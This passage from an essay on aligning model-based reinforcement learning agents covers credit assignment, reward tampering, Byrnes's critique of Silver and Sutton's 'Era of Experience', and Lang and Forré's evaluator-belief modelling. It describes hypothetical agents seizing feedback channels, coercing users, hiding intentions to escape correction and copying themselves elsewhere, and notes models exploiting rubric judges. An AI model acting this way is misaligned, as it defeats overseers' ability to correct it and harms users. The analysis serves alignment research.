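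Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, $V_U$ is the expected score under $U$, and $\pi'$ is a random policy. The formula favours goals that are simple and that the operator pursues much better than chance.

Suppose the operator walks to the red key. The goal "reach the red key" might take 20 bits to specify, and one random policy in 1,000 might do as well at it as the operator. The goal "make exactly these movements" might take 60 bits, and one random policy in a million might do as well. The simpler goal is then about a billion times more probable.

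The estimate should improve as the world model learns more about the operator. But the formula might fit a chess program better than a person, because a chess program pursues a simple goal very well. The three contributors tested the idea only on a very small example. By the end, two of them thought the main problem was *inner misalignment*, in which a learned part of the system, such as the world model, develops goals of its own.

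In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposes manually setting the value that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) assigns to a concept. Developers would play videos to the agent, note which artificial neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing", and edit the critic to give those neurons a very high value. Byrnes assumes that the value of a plan is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so plans that involve human flourishing would become attractive. A comment on the plan adds that an AI might learn such abstract concepts fairly easily, even from text alone.

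But the neurons might instead represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'." To check, Byrnes would study when else they are active and what they connect to. He prefers "human flourishing" to "I am being helpful" partly because developers could find the neurons for sincere helpfulness only by catching the agent being sincerely helpful, and an agent that was pretending would behave the same way. He doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but it lets developers choose the concept themselves rather than rely on a reward to pick it out.

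### How a well-timed reward can credit the wrong concept

In ordinary training, the reward has to determine which concept the agent learns to value. Byrnes uses *credit assignment* for the process that attaches value to concepts. He argues that, to a first approximation, a brain-like learner credits whatever it is thinking about when the reward arrives. For example, someone who wins a prize might credit their hard work or their lucky underwear.

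Which concept the agent learns to value is a separate question from which step deserves the credit. Suppose the agent reaches the red key at step 5, receives a first-arrival reward at that step, and correctly works out which earlier moves helped. At step 5, four things are true: the agent is facing the key, it is standing in the corner where the key has always been, the description of the rollout has just gained the words "went to the red key", and the reward signal has just switched on. All four coincide with the reward, so timing can't show which one the agent should value.

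An example that leaves out the corner shows how a learner might divide the credit among the other three concepts. Each concept has a value that starts at 0, and the learner predicts the reward by adding up the values of the concepts that are present. After each error, it adjusts those values by equal amounts. Training continues until the errors disappear.

| What the learner has experienced | Value of facing the key | Value of the description | Value of the reward signal |
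|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct descriptions, all rewarded | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Also some false descriptions, which were rewarded | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also some false descriptions, which a fault left unrewarded | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even rare false positive rewards eventually move all the credit away from the key, because the learner needs the other concepts to predict those rewards. No experience would count against the reward signal, since it is on whenever a reward arrives. In a similar example from Byrnes about honesty, a trainer punishes only the lies they discover, so a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying fit the same history.

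The order of learning matters too. If the agent has already learned that facing the key is worth 1, it predicts correct rewards without error, so a concept it acquires later gets no credit. Byrnes calls this a "finders keepers" property. An agent that learned about its reward signal late might therefore keep valuing the key. But in the toy calculation, false positive rewards would create new errors, and the values would still end up as in the second row.

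Byrnes thinks a capable agent need not end up wanting to trigger its own reward. A person can know that cocaine is intensely pleasurable without wanting it, because reading about a reward changes our values much less than experiencing it does. Similarly, an agent might know that it could tamper with its reward without wanting to. Developers face a problem with either kind of critic, since one that predicted reward perfectly would rate tampering highly, while an imperfect one may differ from the intended goal in ways nobody chose.

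Keeping the reward signal out of the agent's observations would help, at least at first, but the agent could still learn about the signal in other ways, such as by reading about how developers train agents.

### Misdescribed outcomes and unstated wishes

Even an agent that valued exactly what its describer reported could fail by searching for outcomes the describer misjudges. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 10 would achieve the goal. The describer accepts all 10 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others, or about 100. If the agent picks at random among the accepted plans, it has about a 9% chance of success, although the describer is right about 99% of all the plans. FOUNDER's running agents exploited such errors when they learned to stay in place.

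A more capable agent could interfere with the description. If its reward depends on a message from a person, it might seize the channel that carries the message. A shared representation of text and the world should offer some protection, because a world in which the AI has seized the channel looks more like the sentence "the AI has seized the channel" than like "people are doing well". But the protection is weaker if the model learned from labelled examples. The most accurate way to predict a label is to model the person who types it, so the model might interpret "people are doing well" as a claim about what that person types.

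It also matters whether the agent judges a plan by its present values or by the reward it expects to receive later. As Byrnes points out, someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be deceived into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because they judge that plan by what they value now. Somniloquy has a similar safeguard because its translator sits outside the imagined rollout. If an agent imagined tampering with the translator, the original translator would still describe the result. This safeguard doesn't help with states the original translator already describes wrongly.

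An accurate description can still omit something important. Somniloquy's narrator mentions which objects the agent visited, so a robot that broke a vase on its way to the key would get the same description as one that didn't. An agent with a better grasp of language would know that people who ask for a key don't want their vase broken. This is the best argument for using the agent's own understanding, because people can't list everything they would object to.

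However, knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. Learning more could also change the concept the agent values. Byrnes worries that the ideas an agent associates with "human flourishing" may begin to conflict. The agent might have to decide, for example, whether the concept covers people who have greatly altered their bodies and minds with technology, and developers have no control over the answer under his plan. More knowledge therefore improves what the agent values only if the agent revises the concept as people would want.

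### The debate over the "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose a different way to connect words to reward. They argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, because experts who judge an action in advance can't reward a good strategy they fail to appreciate. For example, someone who has tasted a cake can give more useful feedback than an expert who has only read the recipe.

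In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user states a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback about the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. They call this *bi-level optimisation*, because the agent learns from the measurements while the user's feedback corrects the choice of measurements.

Here the sentence determines which sensors to use, so the agent is again rewarded for what they show. The reward then depends less on a narrator's account, but the problem of the red pixels returns. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes objects that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the agent would have a reason to manipulate or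 coerce the user into reporting it. Byrnes argues that if every available combination of signals would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever method for choosing between them doesn't help.

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct the reward as problems appear. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. They don't promise perfect alignment and accept that agents working independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers.

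The main disagreement is about whether the corrections would come in time. Byrnes agrees that developers can fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and avoid it, for example by hiding what it intends to do. He also points out that an agent chooses plans using its critic, and the reward corrects the critic only after the agent has acted, which would be too late if the agent had copied itself to another computer.

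Byrnes supports his claim about combinations of signals with examples rather than a proof, and the most serious examples require an agent that can overpower or outwit people. Silver and Sutton's approach could work well for a fitness assistant whose mistakes are easy to see and undo. It is much less convincing for an agent that pursues a goal over several years, which is the kind of agent they want to build.

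In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that such failures will return as a serious problem because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. That code can still use a goal written in words by calling a language model to judge whether behaviour fits it, as rubric-based training does. Byrnes replies that a learned component inside the reward function changes how an agent can game it but doesn't prevent gaming. The cases where language models learned to exploit their rubric judges support this, although they don't show that an agent would coerce anyone.

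### Crediting what the evaluator believed

When people reward behaviour they have misunderstood, another remedy is to work out what they thought they were rewarding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the training system accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped it, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead.

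Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "the ball was grasped" and "the ball was lifted". For a trajectory $\xi$, the vector $\lambda(\xi)$ records how far each feature was really present. For an observation $o$, such as a video, $\epsilon(o)$ records how far the evaluator believes each was present. With $R$ for how much the evaluator values each feature, the true return and the evaluator's feedback are

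$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply each feature by its value and add the results. Suppose the evaluator believes a video shows a grasp but no lift, so $\epsilon(o) = (1, 0)$, and gives a score of 1. This implies that a grasp is worth 1. The hand actually did neither, so $\lambda(\xi) = (0, 0)$ and the true return is 0. Ordinary training would have given that behaviour a reward of 1.

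The feedback may still not identify which feature matters. If the evaluator believes that every approved video shows both a grasp and a lift, a score of 1 could mean that only the grasp matters, only the lift matters, or both do. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the key and its description. The ambiguity is harmless if the robot can never do one without the other. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to score a video that they believe shows only one of the two. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs *linearly cover* the combinations of features possible in the environment, meaning that weighted sums of the belief vectors can reproduce them all.

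Nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré also show that a substitute model can be enough. It must be able to represent every return and feedback function that the true model allows, and leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

The same idea could apply to a mistaken narrator. If developers knew when the narrator confused red with blue, they could correct for the error. However, the system would also need an accurate record of what the agent did, which the evaluator often lacked. And correcting the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent's critic will attach value to the right concept.

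### What an experiment would have to separate

The faulty reward is enough to explain why agents exploited FOUNDER's cosine reward or a rubric judge, so their behavior doesn't show that they valued the wrong concept. To test Byrnes's argument about concepts, researchers would have to train an agent on a correct reward and then separate things that had always occurred together during training.

Because the BabyAI room never changed, the agents' perfect scores can't show whether they learned to find the red key or to go to a particular place. Moving the key after training would help distinguish the two. Testing whether an agent values the description or the reward signal is harder, because nothing in the room represents either of them.

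Researchers could add a screen that shows the narrator's latest sentence and a switch that changes the sentence. During training, the switch would do nothing and the screen would always be accurate. Afterwards, they could turn the switch on, let the agent learn how it works without reward, and see whether it goes to the key or changes the sentence. Even this experiment wouldn't test Byrnes's prediction that a capable agent would hide its intentions, because testing that requires an agent that can anticipate what its developers will do.
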